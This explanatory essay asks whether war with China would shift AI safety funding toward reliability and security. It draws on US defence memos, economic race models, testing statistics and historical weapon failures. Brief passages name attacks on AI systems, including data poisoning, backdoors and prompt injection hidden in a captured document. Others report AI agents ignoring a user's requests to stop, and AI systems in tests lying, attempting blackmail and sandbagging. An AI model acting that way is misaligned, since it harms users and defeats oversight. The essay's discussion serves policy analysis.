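# Whether war would redirect AI safety work toward reliability and security rather than abandon it

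## What counts as AI safety work, and what the claim says

AI safety work is a loose name for research, testing and engineering meant to keep artificial intelligence from causing harm. AI companies do much of it, and universities, nonprofit test groups and government agencies do the rest. It ranges from measuring how often a drone's camera system mistakes a bus for a tank to testing whether a chatbot would help someone make a biological weapon. If the United States and China went to war over Taiwan, which makes most of the world's most advanced chips, governments and AI companies would have to decide which parts of this work to keep.

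One view is that war would redirect AI safety work rather than end it. On this view, engineering for reliability and security would grow because armies need systems that behave predictably and that an enemy cannot hijack. Work without a battlefield use, such as testing a model for discrimination, would lose its funding and staff.

The case for growth starts from soldiers' desire for weapons that work. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote the US directive on autonomous weapons, told Jordan Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that "nobody wants their weapons to work more than militaries". Commanders and operators have strong reasons to make weapons reliable because they may die if one fails. Paul Scharre, of the Washington think tank CNAS, makes a similar argument in CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026). In 2003, he writes, the US Army's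 Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft, in part because its automation left the operators unsure how it worked. After the second shootdown, the military no longer trusted the Patriot and in effect took it offline for the rest of the invasion of Iraq.

Horowitz's argument has limits, some of which he acknowledges. It assumes that a human answers for every use of force and that the Pentagon follows the law and its own rules. It also applies better to people in the field than to their superiors. Horowitz worries more about senior leaders who rely too heavily on AI planning tools, because the procedures and training that bind a drone crew do not necessarily bind a defence secretary. The people choosing a system presumably have less incentive to insist that it works the further they are from the consequences of failure.

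The prediction that war would lead to cuts in AI safety work is based on the idea that war makes skilled people and time scarce, and that a test that protects people outside the army does little to help the army soon.

### Redirection, abandonment and relabelling

Redirection means the mix of safety work changes while the total holds steady or grows. For example, evaluators who used to test for bias now test whether systems withstand jamming. Abandonment means the total collapses because speed takes priority even over testing that soldiers would want. A third, less visible possibility is relabelling, in which policies and contracts keep the language of safety but nobody does the work it describes.

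Relabelling and redirection look the same on paper. Telling them apart requires knowing how many testers an agency employs, what failures they found, and whether anyone ever held back a system because of those failures.

Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, describe something close to relabelling, which they call "safety revisionism". Their main targets are the AI industry and organisations devoted to AI safety, which they accuse of borrowing terms from safety engineering and stripping them of their meaning. A safety case, for instance, is traditionally a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for one application in one defined setting. Khlaaf and West object that AI developers now use the phrase for general assurances about a model, such as that it will not cause a catastrophe, without quantifying the risk. Safety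 engineers traditionally set numerical limits. At the strictest of their four "safety integrity levels", a protective function may fail no more than once in every 10,000 times that it has to act.

They also define "safety" narrowly. In their view, alignment research and tests of a model's dangerous capabilities mostly concern what a system or its user intends, rather than the hazards of a particular use. In October 2024 the Biden White House used a much wider definition in National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), its directive on AI in national security. There "AI safety" covered harm to individuals and society from malicious use, misapplication, failures, accidents and unintended behaviour. President Trump has since rescinded the memorandum, but its definition is better for the question about war, because the narrow one would exclude from the start much of the work most exposed to cuts.

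### The kinds of work

Horowitz described to Schneider a weapon that flies to an area, takes pictures, runs each one through an image classifier and attacks when the classifier finds a Russian tank. Reliability testing means showing that classifier thousands of pictures taken in the conditions its designers planned for, then counting the tanks it misses and the tractors it mistakes for tanks.

Robustness testing measures how well a system works when conditions change. For example, testers might take a classifier trained on pictures of forests, use it in the desert, and measure how far its accuracy falls. Security work adds an enemy who is trying to make the system fail. Scharre lists several ways to do so: corrupting the training data, planting a hidden backdoor, or feeding a language model text that contains malicious instructions (prompt injection). A security team might put such an instruction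 in a captured document and see whether the model that summarises intelligence reports follows it.

Alignment research concerns whether a system pursues the objectives people intended for it. Scharre gives the mild example of a safety researcher at Meta whose AI agent began rapidly deleting her inbox and ignored her requests to stop. He adds that in tests, AI systems have lied to users, tried to blackmail them and deliberately performed below their ability. Alignment researchers try to find out why such behaviour arises and how to train it away. Defence analysts already consider it a military problem, which is the subject of CNAS's working paper *Off Target* (2026). Part of the dispute is whether the system should follow the intentions of the developer, the commander or the public.

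A refusal is a model's trained habit of declining certain requests, such as one for a nerve-agent recipe, whereas a usage limit is a rule in a contract. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had two usage limits, against use in lethal autonomous weapons and in domestic mass surveillance. Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, trace the company's break with the Pentagon to its unwillingness to drop these limits.

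Misuse evaluation tests whether a model would help someone do serious harm. Testers might give it a replica of a power company's network and see whether it can break in. This costs little compared with training a model. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, puts the yearly budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that run similar tests, at about $5 million and $15 million. It guesses that a large AI company might spend $25 million on the same work, about 0.1 per cent of the $25 billion or more needed to train GPT-6, then still to come. The figures are rough, and the essay reports that people at AI companies considered complexity and staffing larger burdens. But if the figures are roughly right, a wartime government would have little financial reason to drop misuse evaluation.

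Societal-harm evaluation covers harm to people other than a system's users. Researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center describe military software that pauses an attack when it detects civilians passing through the target area or emblems on humanitarian sites. An evaluation would measure how often that software fails to detect a family on the road. This category also includes tests for discrimination, unlawful surveillance and manipulation.

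### Four official terms

The US government has its own terms for the part of this work it wants, set out in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026. The memorandum aims to speed up the use of AI across the military and the intelligence agencies, under four headings: adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. It replaced Biden's NSM-25. In its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the White House blamed NSM-25 for burdening adoption with "ideological mandates" and for leaving the military dependent on single suppliers.

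The word "safety" does not appear in NSPM-11. To meet its assurance requirements, agencies must make sure their AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Section 6 defines each property.

| Term | Definition in NSPM-11, slightly reworded | For a drone that hunts tanks |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The system performs as required, without failure, under given conditions | It finds tanks in the terrain and weather its designers planned for |
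| Robustness | The system keeps up a level of performance in varied circumstances, even beyond its intended operating conditions | It still finds them in snow, smoke or an unfamiliar country |
| Steerability | People can shape the system's internal behaviour so that it pursues a given set of objectives | Its makers can train it to pass over ambulances, and it does |
| Controllability | People can monitor the system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action when needed | An operator sees it turn toward the wrong road and calls it off |

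These are serious engineering goals, and agencies have orders to prioritize research on them. But what each definition means in practice depends on who writes the requirements behind "as required" or who sets the "given" objectives. In his half of the commentary with Horowitz, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, takes "steerable" to mean steerable to the commander's intent, so the commander sets the objectives.

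Other parts of the document address harm to outsiders. The opening section mentions precise operations that minimise harm to civilians, and the accountability section rules out unlawful surveillance. *Speed Over Caution* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) calls these some of the clearest civil-liberties commitments in any US policy on AI, but points out that no dedicated oversight mechanism or reporting duty backs them. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, was blunter and wrote of "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). Horowitz sees more continuity with Biden's policy than change, though he doubts that many people trust this White House to carry it out.

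The text of NSPM-11 fits redirection well, but whether it turns out to be relabelling depends on what the agencies build. One early sign is poor. On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon went from one approved supplier of frontier AI on its most highly classified networks to eight. A commentary in War on the Rocks, an online defence policy journal, noted no matching growth in evaluation facilities, staff or legal capacity.

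### Why reliable does not mean safe

Even if the work on all four properties is real, it might not make anyone safer. Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at MIT, has argued this for decades. She came to the idea by accident, as she recalled in MIT News' *Q&A with Nancy Leveson*. Early in her career, an engineer at Hughes Aircraft called for help with a new torpedo that had 15 microprocessors, and when she said it sounded like a reliability problem, he told her it was a safety problem.

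In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson defines reliability as the probability that something meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions, which is nearly the wording of NSPM-11. She defines safety as the absence of accidents, meaning unplanned and unacceptable losses. A chemical plant that makes its product on schedule while leaking poison into the air is reliable but unsafe. She argues that many accidents in complex systems happen without any part failing, because parts that each work as specified can be dangerous in combination.

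Equipment that would pass a test against its specification can still contribute to a fatal accident, as happened in Afghanistan in December 2001. An American airman calling in a strike on Taliban positions had worked out the enemy's coordinates on a satellite-positioning unit. He then changed its batteries, which made the unit automatically display its own location. He read out those numbers without re-entering the target, and a B-52 dropped a 2,000-pound guided bomb on his own side. It killed three American soldiers and about 25 of their Afghan allies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The U.S. Bomb That Nearly Killed Karzai*; the Pentagon had at first put the Afghan dead at six. The positioning unit had worked as designed, and the bomb had gone exactly where its crew sent it.

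In this case the dead were American soldiers and their allies, so the military had a strong reason to fix the problem. If the wrong coordinates had been those of a village, the equipment would have been just as reliable and the accident just as bad, but the military would probably have felt less pressure to redesign the display.

Leveson distinguishes between requirements, which come from the mission, and constraints, which set the acceptable ways of carrying it out. The two sometimes conflict. For example, the most effective protections against a nuclear bomb exploding by accident, short of not building it, also make it less likely to explode on command. An army at war puts great weight on the mission, so it could spend more on reliability while loosening the constraints that protect everybody else. A boom in reliability engineering would therefore confirm the prediction of growth but provide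 little evidence of how safe the systems were.

### A rehearsal for wartime choices

Nobody can observe how Washington would treat AI safety work in a war with China. The closest evidence is the AI strategy memo that the Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Department of Defense, issued on 9 January 2026. It was one of three memoranda the department issued that day, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's alert *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). Secretary Pete Hegseth aimed to turn the armed forces into an "AI-first" force. He set up seven showcase projects with monthly progress reports and asked for the newest commercial models to reach the troops within 30 days of public release.

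The memo bears on the claim because Hegseth told officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war" when speed and caution conflict. He listed test and evaluation among the areas to clear of "blockers". He also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment, and he may have meant agreement among offices as much as the behaviour of AI systems, so the sentence is weaker evidence about alignment research than it first appears.

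It is only a partial preview. Hegseth's orders bind one department and leave AI companies free to run their own research. The board he created to remove barriers can waive only non-statutory requirements, so any testing Congress has required by law stays in force. In a real war, Congress might loosen or tighten those laws.

The urgency in the January memo is also that of war, but the other conditions of war are missing. In combat, bad systems kill their users, and commanders quickly learn which ones to switch off, as they did with the Patriot. An army at war might therefore insist on more reliability than the memo suggests, but it might have less computing power to achieve it. A shooting war would probably destroy much of Taiwan's chip manufacturing, according to the online essay *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, and safety researchers would then compete with everyone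 else for the remaining computing power.

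## How war changes which safety work gets paid for

A government at war would have to divide limited money, staff and computing power among the types of safety work. The case for redirection is a prediction about how that division would change as winning came to matter more. A small model, with payoffs invented for illustration, makes the reasoning easier to check.

### Dividing a fixed budget

Suppose one funder, such as a defence ministry, pays for all the work. Work of type i has a military payoff mᵢ, which is what it adds to the chance of winning as the military judges it. It also has a public payoff sᵢ, which is what it adds to the safety of everyone else. The funder puts a weight w, between 0 and 1, on winning, and so values type i at

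aᵢ = w·mᵢ + (1 − w)·sᵢ

Returns diminish because testers usually find the most common faults first. In the model, spending xᵢ on type i brings a benefit of aᵢ·ln(xᵢ), so doubling the spending always adds the same amount of benefit. An extra dollar on type i brings aᵢ/xᵢ. If that figure is higher for reliability than for alignment, the funder gains by moving money from alignment to reliability until the two figures are equal. When the figures are equal for all types, type i receives a share of the budget equal to aᵢ divided by the sum of all the a's.

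The example covers four types of work and leaves out misuse evaluation for simplicity. Reliability and security each get a military payoff of 8 and a public payoff of 4. The military payoff is high because failures can harm an army's own troops, which gives it a reason to pay for safer systems. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) describes the same incentive among firms that build on an AI model. They bear costs when the model is unsafe, so they want safer models and the supplier can charge them more.

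Alignment gets 3 and 8. Its military payoff is above zero because a state that loses control of its AI endangers every state, including itself, as *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues. Societal-harm evaluation gets 0 and 4. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that companies have less incentive to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that many harms from AI fall on third parties. Zero is still a harsh score, since an army that kills civilians can lose allies and informants.

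A weight of 0.2 on winning stands for peace and 0.8 for war.

| Type of work | Military payoff | Public payoff | Share in peace | Share in war | Wartime total that keeps spending level (peace = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 8 | 4 | 24% | 37.5% | 65 |
| Security | 8 | 4 | 24% | 37.5% | 65 |
| Alignment | 3 | 8 | 35% | 21% | 170 |
| Societal harm | 0 | 4 | 16% | 4% | 388 |

War raises a type of work's share of funding when its ratio of military to public payoff is higher than the ratio for all the work together, which here is 19 to 20. A high military payoff alone is therefore not enough. If commanders came to value alignment as much as reliability, and scored it 8, its share would still fall from about 38 per cent in peace to 34 per cent in war, because the public already values it so highly. Without that change in commanders' views, its share would fall to 21 per cent,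 so persuading them that alignment matters would prevent most of the loss.

The last column shows how much funding for each kind of work depends on the total budget. Suppose the peacetime budget is $100 million, with about $24 million for reliability and about $35 million for alignment. If war leaves the total unchanged, reliability funding rises to $37.5 million and alignment funding drops to $21 million. Reliability would still get more than in peacetime unless the total fell by more than about 35 per cent. To keep alignment funding level, the total would have to rise by about 70 per cent.

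Whether war redirects safety work or leads to its abandonment depends on the size of the total budget as well as how it is divided. Total safety spending could fall by 30 per cent while spending on reliability rose, and an official could still accurately say that reliability budgets were growing.

### Models that trade safety against speed

Most published models of AI races instead address how much safety competitors give up to go faster. The best known is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's project then succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise ends in disaster.

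A successful project is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, each losing team gets 1 minus its "enmity" e, so for a team with an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team that cuts safety slightly becomes a little more likely to win, but it also makes disaster a little more likely in the cases where it would have won anyway. These effects balance at a safety level of μ/(e·n), where e is the teams' enmity and n is the number of teams, or at full safety if that figure exceeds 1. With two teams, maximum enmity (e = 1) and μ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams and the same enmity and μ, it is 80 per cent. If there are two teams and their enmity falls to 0.5, both choose full safety.

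In this example, the chance of disaster rises from one half to two thirds if the two bitter rivals learn their capabilities. A war between the United States and China would presumably push enmity close to its maximum, which is the worst case in the model.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, adds time and learning. Two states gradually learn about a risky technology. In each period, each state can wait, deploy a modest version that it understands well, or deploy the most capable version it can build. The most capable version gives a state a better chance of winning but is also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both. Both states would still rather lose than suffer the disaster.

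In these results, higher enmity never lowers the risk of disaster. Falling behind can raise the risk when enmity is high and the trailing state still has a fair chance of winning, because that state deploys technology it does not yet know how to use safely. If it catches up, the risk can fall because it can compete with a safer version.

Stafford and colleagues also found that safety improvements can backfire. In one example with low enmity, both states always deploy their most capable versions if each attempt carries less than about a 17 per cent chance of disaster. Slightly above that, the state that is behind may hold off, which lowers the overall risk. Research that cut the danger from 18 to 16 per cent could therefore make a disaster more likely. Military reliability work could have the same effect, since commanders will use a more dependable weapon in more places. But this is less likely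 between bitter enemies, because they may already be using their riskiest versions, in which case making those versions safer would simply reduce the risk.

Later models also treat safety as a single quantity. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a country's safety policy is a number from 0 to 1, where 1 is a moratorium. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. They find that when an industry's total resources are fixed, having more firms shifts resources from safety to speed.

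In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates that three racing AI companies would pass through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months, and that a common rule on research would extend it to 69 months. The chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent with racing and 4.1 per cent with the rule. The 75 per cent is an input taken from a scenario, so the comparison matters more than the level. Forcing every company to raise safety research from 5 to 25 per cent of its computing power would lower the chance only to 53.6 per cent. If Gan is right, a war that expanded alignment budgets but also sped up AI development could leave the world in more danger.

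### What changes when safety is split by type

The race models assume that all safety work sets the competitor back. That assumption suits the danger they were built for, which Gan reads as misalignment. Armstrong and colleagues cite research on giving AI human-compatible values as an example of the precautions they mean. The assumption suits a tank classifier less well. Testing the classifier in snow takes time, but a classifier that works in snow also helps to win the battle. In the terms of *Racing to the Precipice*, some of the safety work would add to a team's score.

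The allocation model can include speed as a competing use of the same money, with a military payoff of k and a public payoff of zero. If the budget for speed and safety together is fixed, reliability's share rises in wartime when k is below 21, falls when k is above 21, and stays at a fifth when k is exactly 21. War therefore cuts reliability spending only if speed is worth more than two and a half times as much to the military as reliability. Alignment's share falls in wartime at any value of k, and when k is 21 it drops from 29 to 11 per cent.

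The race models and the redirection claim are therefore compatible. Racing can deprive alignment research of resources while reliability work grows, as long as commanders do not value speed far above everything else. No one has measured how much weight they give to speed (k). The January 2026 strategy memo, which ranks the risk of moving too slowly above the risk of "imperfect alignment", suggests that the Pentagon's leaders would give it a lot.

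### Benefits that arrive after the battle

So far, the model has treated every payoff as immediate. In a war, the military payoff of safety work depends on whether it arrives before the fighting is decided. Suppose the war has a 10 per cent chance of ending each month and a reliability project takes a year. The chance that the war is still going when the project finishes is about 28 per cent, so the project's military payoff shrinks from 8 to about 2.3. Its share of the wartime budget falls to 18 per cent, below its peacetime share of 24 per cent. Redesigning a sensor or building a new test range would lose value through this kind of delay, but a test that finds a fault within days would keep its full value.

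This hurts alignment research most because its largest benefits may come late. In Gan's model, three quarters of the danger falls in the last 3 months of the 18-month race. A year of safety research beforehand cuts the danger at every later stage by almost two thirds, but a general looking at the results halfway through would see little benefit from the spending.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) similarly argues that rival countries face an immediate risk of defeat by a stronger opponent, while misalignment is a future risk. If alignment work slows the growth of capability, each country does only the minimum it can get away with. The argument doesn't apply to alignment work that makes a system more useful now. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms choosing how fast to develop AI and finds that they are more likely to hold back together when they care more about the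 future. War would push governments to care less about it.

A long war would weaken the effect, but only if the government expected a long war from the start. A government that expects to fight for five years has good reason to pay for work that takes a year. Leaders who plan for a short war will put off slow projects, and may then lack results they need in the second year.

### Effort goes where someone is measuring

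Work with high and immediate military value can still be neglected if nobody can tell whether it was done well. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains why with an economic model of employees who have several duties. One of its examples is paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills on the exam and neglect curiosity and clear writing, which the exam did not measure.

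In the model, an employee divides effort between a task the employer can measure and one it cannot. If the measure is perfectly accurate, and the employer wants some effort on both, the best bonus rate for the measured task is

B₁ − B₂·(C₁₂/C₂₂)

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks, respectively. C₁₂ is how much harder extra work on one task becomes as the employee does more of the other, and C₂₂ is how quickly extra work on the unmeasured task becomes harder as the employee does more of it. If work on one task doesn't make the other harder, C₁₂ is zero and the bonus should equal B₁. The more that work on one task makes the other harder, and the more the unmeasured task matters, the smaller the bonus should be.

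Sometimes it is best not to reward the work that can be checked. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe a builder who can put effort into finishing a house on time or into taking care over details. The owner can check only the first. If a house built without care is worthless, the owner should pay a flat fee with no reward for finishing on time.

A weapons tester is in much the same position as the builder. A superior can easily count the systems a test office clears and the days it takes, but can hardly tell whether the testers looked hard for a rare failure or stopped at the first clean result. Under a deployment deadline, a tester who wants a good record will clear systems quickly, so the reliability budget could double without testers finding many more faults.

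Military intelligence has a similar problem. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez recorded in October 2025, Paul Scharre described VRYAN, a 1980s Soviet system meant to predict an American surprise attack by combining signs such as the stockpiling of blood and the movements of political leaders. The KGB judged its agents by whether they brought in information, so the agents sent in reports, and much of the data was bogus.

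Whether progress can be measured also affects which alignment research survives. Hendrycks and colleagues call problems with clear criteria for success "tame" and problems without them "wicked". A funder who wants monthly results will probably pay for tame work, such as getting current systems to follow instructions, rather than wicked work, such as searching for dangers that nobody has thought of.

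Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedy is to give the easily measured tasks to one person, with strong incentives, and the rest to someone else, with weak ones. For an army, that is an argument for keeping testers in a separate office whose pay and promotions do not depend on delivery dates. A government in a hurry might be tempted to fold the testers into the teams that deliver the systems, which would remove that separation.

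### A race to the bottom, and the people it hurts

Scharre is the best-known proponent of the view that competition could damage even the testing that armies want. In CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019), he argued that talk of an AI arms race creates new dangers. He developed the point in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), arguing that a country that believes it is in a race may cut testing short to field its systems first, and that its rivals may do the same. He thought this could happen even though military spending on AI was too small to count as an arms race (one estimate put it at $5 billion in 2020, about 0.7 per cent of the US defence budget). He called it a "race to the bottom" on safety and thought the risk could be especially serious in wartime.

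His evidence is that armed forces tolerate accidents. From 2006 to 2020, more than 5,000 American service members died in accidents unrelated to combat, nearly a third of all deaths in the forces. The V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that tilts its rotors to fly like a plane, crashed four times during development, killing 30 people. Even in peacetime, with no enemy about to field a better aircraft, schedule pressure led the programme to run only 33 of 103 planned tests of a condition in which a rotor loses lift. That condition later caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 people. The programme's manager said that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than finishing the tests.

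The usual reply is that an unreliable weapon harms the side using it first, and Scharre accepts much of this argument. He wrote in 2021 that armed forces have strong institutional reasons to want robust and secure systems, and often compromise on size, weight or ease of use to get them. He told Rodriguez that American officers have a healthy scepticism about AI, and that armies ultimately adopt what works on the battlefield.

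But self-interest did not prevent the Osprey crashes, which killed the owner's own people. Stafford and colleagues point to a much larger case. During the Second World War, as the US military rushed to adopt new aircraft, aviation accidents on American soil killed more than 15,000 people. They also ran a version of their model in which a disaster harms mainly the state that causes it, and found that the prize for winning was still enough to make states cut corners.

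Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested something similar on people. They paired about 340 participants, who chose between safe and unsafe development in each round of a race. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe one moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices also raised the player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying, up to 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

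Participants often chose the unsafe option, and did so about as often when the maximum was 90 per cent as when it was 60. They were more likely to take risks after their opponent had done so, and when they had fallen behind. The researchers had not planned the analyses behind these last two findings, so the findings are weaker evidence than the main comparison.

The experiment is a harsh test of the reply because the setback came only at the end, so players could not learn from failures along the way. In a real war, an army sees its weapons fail and can respond, as the US military did after the Patriot shootdowns of 2003. Self-interest should therefore protect reliability best in systems that soldiers use every day, where faults show up quickly and the people who suffer can complain. It offers much less protection for systems that almost never face the event they were built for. Scharre's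 example is an AI that estimates the chance of a surprise attack. It could run for years without a visible mistake, and he sees no good way to find out whether it works.

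## Reliability testing when speed comes first

The number of trials needed to show that a weapon is reliable rises steeply with the standard of reliability. A target-recognition system that works 99 per cent of the time has a probability of 0.99ⁿ of passing n trials in a row. That probability first drops below 5 per cent at 299 trials, so 299 successes in a row give testers 95 per cent confidence that a system is at least 99 per cent reliable. Showing 99.9 per cent reliability with the same confidence takes 2,995 successes in a row.

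| Reliability to show | Trials needed, with no failures | Time at ten trials a day |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 3 days |
| 99% | 299 | 30 days |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 300 days |
| 99.99% | 29,956 | about 8 years |

Any failure makes the test longer. If the system fails once, the testers need 473 trials rather than 299 to show 99 per cent reliability. A good system can also fail the test through bad luck. One that is 99.9 per cent reliable has about a one in four chance of failing at least once in 299 trials.

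The arithmetic assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Testers learn little about tanks in a town from three hundred pictures of the same tank in the same forest. The arithmetic also assumes that the system stays the same. When a developer retrains a model, the new version may fail on cases that the old one handled, and the count can go back to zero. Testers can keep some credit from earlier trials if they show that the two versions behave alike, which also takes trials.

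How much this matters under a deadline depends on the kind of trial. A computer can run 2,995 stored pictures through a classifier in minutes. A drone crew might manage ten flights a day, so a month of flights would be just enough to show 99 per cent reliability, but only about a tenth of the number needed to show 99.9 per cent.

### Wald's sequential test

War can also lead to shorter tests. In 1943 Abraham Wald, a mathematician in a Columbia University group doing statistical work for the US armed forces, found a way to stop a trial as soon as the evidence was good enough. The idea grew out of a complaint by a navy captain, Garret Schuyler. He thought a seasoned officer watching a long firing test could often tell early how it would end, but the rules required firing every round.

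In Wald's method, testers keep a running score. Suppose a good fuse fails 5 per cent of the time and a bad one 15 per cent, and the testers accept a 10 per cent risk of rejecting the good one and a 10 per cent risk of accepting the bad one. The bad fuse is three times as likely to fail, so each failure adds the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.10, to the score. It is slightly less likely to work (85 per cent against 95), so each success subtracts about 0.11. The testers reject the fuse if the score reaches 2.20 and accept it if the score falls to −2.20. They can therefore reject it after two failures at the start or accept it after 20 straight successes.

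On average, the test takes about 35 trials if the fuse is good and about 25 if it is bad. A test with a fixed number of trials and the same error risks needs about 55. Even when the true failure rate falls between the good and bad rates, the average is only about 40. Using fewer trials matters when each one destroys a shell. The US government kept the method secret until 1945.

Rare failures are still hard to find with Wald's test. To tell a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 100, with the same error risks, testers need at least 243 straight successes before they can accept the lower rate.

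In December 2025 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, gave the Pentagon similar advice in 13 recommendations for faster weapons testing. GAO wanted programmes to involve testers from the start, test in repeated short rounds and make more use of digital twins, which are computer models of a real system. The Pentagon agreed with seven recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. By August 2026 it had acted on none of them, according to a letter from members of Congress published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026).

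### Weapons that failed in combat

Between the world wars, the US Navy skipped the most important trials of its Mark 14 torpedo. The torpedo carried a secret exploder that was supposed to sense a ship's magnetic field and set off the charge under the keel. Each torpedo cost about $10,000, a large sum in a Depression budget, and the navy wanted its test torpedoes back, so crews fired them with water-filled practice heads, which weighed less than live warheads. The navy had tried the magnetic exploder with live explosive only twice, in 1926, against an old submarine, and one of the two shots failed to go off.

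After Pearl Harbor, submarine captains found three faults in their torpedo, each of which hid the next. It ran about ten feet too deep. Its magnetic exploder often fired too early or not at all. The backup, a pin meant to fire when the torpedo struck a hull, tended to jam on a square hit. In July 1943 the submarine *Tinosa* fired nine carefully aimed torpedoes at a large, motionless Japanese ship, and all nine were duds.

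The repair took about 21 months. The Bureau of Ordnance, which had designed the torpedo, at first blamed the crews. In June 1942 submariners in Western Australia fired torpedoes through a fishing net to prove that they ran deep. A year later Admiral Nimitz ordered his captains to switch off the magnetic exploder. In August 1943 crews in Hawaii fired torpedoes at a cliff and dropped dummy warheads from a crane. About seven in ten of the dropped warheads failed when they landed squarely. Boats carrying torpedoes with better firing pins went to sea at the end of September.

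A handful of live shots before the war would have exposed that last fault. If seven in ten square hits are duds, the chance that three in a row explode is under 3 per cent. The men who fired the torpedoes needed them to work, but the people who decided how to test them worked in Rhode Island and Washington and did not go on patrol.

The Patriot air-defence system failed in a way that short tests could not have caught. On 25 February 1991, an Iraqi Scud missile killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. The Patriot battery guarding them never fired. Its software counted time in tenths of a second, and a tiny rounding error grew with every tick. The Army had expected crews to run the system for a few hours before moving it, but this battery had been on for about 100 hours. Its clock was off by a third of a second, long enough for a Scud to travel more than half a kilometre,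 so the radar searched the wrong part of the sky.

Israeli forces had noticed the drift two weeks earlier and warned the Americans. The Army wrote a correction within days, but it reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. War had cut the time for a repair from months to about two weeks.

The friendly-fire losses of 2003, which led the military to sideline the Patriot, came from rare errors in a heavily used system. In March a battery mistook a British Tornado jet for an anti-radar missile and killed its crew of two. A British inquiry found that the system's rules for recognising such missiles were too broad. In April another Patriot killed the pilot of a US Navy jet. The Pentagon's Defense Science Board later noted that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties past some 60 Patriot units. That gave the system millions of chances to misidentify a friendly plane, so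 even a very small error rate could lead to deaths.

### Testing as a "blocker"

The January 2026 strategy memo puts American policy closer to the Mark 14 than to Wald. In it, Hegseth listed test and evaluation among the "blockers" and made the 30-day deadline for new models a "primary procurement criterion". He said in a speech at SpaceX that month that barriers in testing were "now treated as operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences", according to Lopez's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. The Barrier Removal Board, which can waive non-statutory rules, sits in the Pentagon's research office and meets monthly.

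The 30 days must cover both testing and integration with military networks. AI companies test their models before release, but mostly for general use rather than for choosing targets. A team that runs ten realistic field trials a day could at best show 99 per cent reliability before the deadline, and the supplier might release another version soon afterwards.

In the Department of War memo, Hegseth also asked officials to measure deployment speed, usage and effect on missions, and tied future funding mainly to usage and effect. He named no measure of how often a system fails. Rogelberg (2026) reported in June that the number of Pentagon staff using commercial AI tools had risen from 80,000 in December to 1.5 million, though nobody had shown that their work had improved.

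The memo does allow for some testing. One of its seven showcase projects builds simulations, which could make trials cheap, and Hegseth wanted feedback from operators "within days not years". That may be enough testing for a tool that summarises documents.

Older rules still cover weapons that choose their own targets. Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires realistic testing against an enemy who adapts. Three senior officials must approve most such weapons before formal development begins, and three must approve them again before troops receive them. A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets, missions or surroundings change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it.

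It has two weaknesses here. It covers only weapon systems, so software that recommends targets to a human officer appears to fall outside it. It is also department policy rather than law, so the Barrier Removal Board could in principle waive parts of it. Its definitions were still in dispute in July 2026, and Tan (2026) argued for an update rather than an overhaul in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. By then a Senate panel had approved its own rules, though its vote did not make them law (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026).

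New test facilities have arrived more slowly than new models. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a virtual proving ground for AI and autonomous systems at the Pentagon, starting with a study of what the proving ground would need.

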